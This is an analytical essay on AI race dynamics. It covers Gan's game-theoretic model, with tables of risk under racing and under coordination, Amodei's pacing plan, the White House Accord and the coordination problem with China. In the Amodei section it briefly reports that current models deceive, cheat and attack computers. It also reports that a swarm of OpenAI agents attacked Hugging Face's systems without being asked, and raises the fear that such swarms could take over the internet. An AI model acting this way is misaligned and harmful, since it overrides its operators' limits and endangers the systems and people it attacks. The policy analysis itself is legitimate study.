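Here *r* is the monthly discount on future profits, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. In Gan's main case, *r* is 0.25 percent, *κ* is 0.075 and *π* is one half. A laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals then wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

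| Case | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No shared-hazard effect | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest effect | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing either effect slows the laboratories a great deal, because the two multiply each other. If a laboratory counts only a third of the danger, the danger must be three times as great before it will give up its chance of the prize. Even under a modest agreement in which every laboratory accepted a year's delay, the chance of catastrophe would still be nearly one in two, as the last row shows.

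More safety research reduces the risk less if the race continues. If all three laboratories raised its share from 5 to 25 percent, they would feel safer going faster and would put the remaining 75 percent into capabilities. The risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if they made the same safety effort under a common rule.

#### One laboratory's restraint

If only one laboratory cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the risk falls only to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three laboratories.

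Most of the shortfall comes from the danger in the other two laboratories' systems. By Gan's formulas, the risk would still be about 61 percent if they kept racing as before. They do slow down somewhat, from 50 to 35 percent, because each now has about an even chance of winning and gains slightly less from extra speed. Cutting research to 5 percent would lower the risk to 65 percent if one laboratory did it and to 40 percent if all three did.

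Fudenberg and Koh were more hopeful than Gan about a leader acting alone, because firms in their model can respond to each other as the race goes on. In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one speed for the whole period, so a leader can't slow down for a while and speed up again when a rival gets close.

#### More laboratories

Adding a fourth laboratory makes the other three race harder, because each then takes into account a quarter of the danger instead of a third and has one more rival from which it could take the prize.

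| Laboratories | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

With four or more laboratories, all of them stop serving customers and put every resource not used for safety into capabilities. In this model, wider belief that AGI is near would therefore do harm simply by attracting another competitor. The table rests on the assumption that dividing the field among more laboratories doesn't by itself make it more dangerous. When Gan assumes instead that each extra laboratory brings its own danger, adding laboratories doesn't always make them race harder, but it still raises the total risk in the cases he calculates.

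He also finds that laboratories would slow down as much as under a common rule if they all immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable. None could get ahead, and each would know that its discoveries made everyone's systems more dangerous. In practice, a company could publish late or keep its best ideas private, and foreign rivals would read the papers too. Under full publication, a safety-focused developer that protects its lead through secrecy would also have to give up that lead completely.

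#### What the numbers depend on

Gan takes his figures for racing, 18 months and a 75 percent risk, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they aren't predictions of the model. He also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capabilities, and sets the strength of the contest so that the model produces that split. The prize's share is another assumption.

The value of safety research is also a guess. The AI Futures Project judged that requiring companies to prove their systems safe would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and Gan assumes that a year's pause for safety research at the start would cut it by as much. If the laboratories learned nothing from safety research, the racers would not slow down and the common rule would not require them to, since delay would only mean more time with dangerous systems.

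Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent risk from racing. A common rule then lowers it to 3.8 percent, so coordination removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. In the main case, the contest explains 65 percent of the difference between racing and coordination, averaged over the two orders in which he can remove the effects, but at the lower risk it explains only 44 percent. When he assumes a racing risk below about 12 percent, or a period shorter than about 13 months, he can't reproduce the assumed race.

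The exact figures therefore deserve little trust. The finding that one laboratory's restraint achieves less than everyone's is much more credible, because the other laboratories would still pose a danger. The model also leaves out China, which greatly affects whether American companies could accept a four-year delay.

### Amodei's three steps

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, and suggested a global mechanism loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI argued that same week that democratic governments, not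 companies acting alone, must decide the rules.

In September Amodei set out a plan with three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast unchecked AI progress may go.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

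Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Evaluators don't slow development themselves, but without them a limit on its pace would be hard to trust, because a company could secretly exceed it. Some agreements under the second step would be legally difficult because companies that jointly agree to hold back a product can look very much like a cartel. Amodei thinks these agreements will need government support.

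He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much from the models of the time. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers have something to study. His argument is close to Bostrom's case for pausing late.

Two developments persuaded him to act now. AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

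His November essay turned the plan into proposals for American law. Companies would have to assess risks and submit to outside testing, and the government could block the training or use of a model that was too dangerous. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Lifland supports most of this but would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than block models that reach dangerous levels of ability. Inspectors may find it easier to count chips than to agree on whether a model is dangerous.

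### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unwanted hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outsider checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the other three layers.

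The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were now taking responsibility for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as telling companies to press ahead and "police yourselves".

The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A race is dangerous partly because each company looks after only its own technology. A company could pass every audit and still be unable to slow down without losing to the others.

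Gan therefore expects companies to race as fast under the accord as before. Audits might lead companies to do more safety research, or make that research more productive, but in his model companies respond to the lower risk by racing faster and lose about 26 to 34 percent of the benefit from better research. He doesn't model how well the audits would work. The accord could be justified without slowing anyone down if an auditor stopped a single disastrous release.

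The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they left open the possibility of turning the accord into law. If they later wanted a speed limit, they would already have auditors and a place to negotiate. But a law with only the four layers would still let each company choose its own speed.

### Whether the agreement has to include China

An agreement between American companies would stop them from overtaking one another, but Chinese companies could continue. In July 2026, the measured American lead was about five months on one index and less than two months on another. Even the one-year delay in Gan's model is more than twice the five-month lead, and his best common rule adds more than four years.

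Lifland expects safety work to need far more time than the American lead allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume research under his plan, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while the government tried to slow China down.

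Amodei, who opposes a pause, thinks American export controls can hold China back while companies take reasonable precautions. The disagreement over a pause is partly about how long safety research will take. A longer lead and a domestic speed limit might give researchers enough time if they need a year or two, but probably not if they need ten years, because an American lead is unlikely to last that long.

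Pausing first is also a gamble on how China would respond. The United States would lose some of its lead before getting any promise in return, and a rival that saw little danger might catch up. But China has less reason to believe in American restraint while American companies are moving as fast as they can. Supporters of a treaty admit that it would delay some of AI's benefits, give up America's technological lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. So far the two governments have agreed on a much smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

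More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, have asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, critics said the signatories were naive about China, wanted rules that would suit their own companies, and were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The last criticism is weaker than it sounds because, in Gan's model, a company that stops by itself gets about a quarter of the benefit and bears the commercial cost alone. It can therefore sensibly refuse to stop and still want a law that stops everyone.

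### Whether common rules protect incumbents

The charge that companies want rules for their own benefit is harder to dismiss. Gan's common rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, without counting customers or anyone else. It leaves each laboratory's chance of the prize at one in three and makes a catastrophe much less likely to destroy the prize. Companies that cared nothing for the public would therefore still have a reason to support the rule. Their support is weak evidence that the public would gain, though their self-interest doesn't make the rule a bad one.

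A speed limit could also protect the companies already ahead, because a newcomer can't catch up by working harder if everyone has to move at the same pace. In Gan's model, two laboratories are less dangerous than three, which is a safety argument for keeping newcomers out. An established company could make that argument sincerely or as an excuse, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

A rule's effect on the race depends on how governments write it. A waiting period that applies only to models more capable than any before them would hold back the leader more than its followers, who could keep using older models in their research. This would help challengers catch up with a careful leader. A $50 million licence would do the opposite, because Google could pay for it easily and a small company might have to give up.

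Lawmakers in California and New York tried to spare small companies by setting a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue in their AI safety laws. Amodei cites both laws as examples of how to limit the burden, but start-ups dispute that the threshold frees them from extra costs, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. Revenue is also an awkward measure of danger, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could fall below the threshold while training a model as powerful as anyone's. A threshold based on computing power would cover that laboratory and still exempt a small company that only builds products on other people's models.
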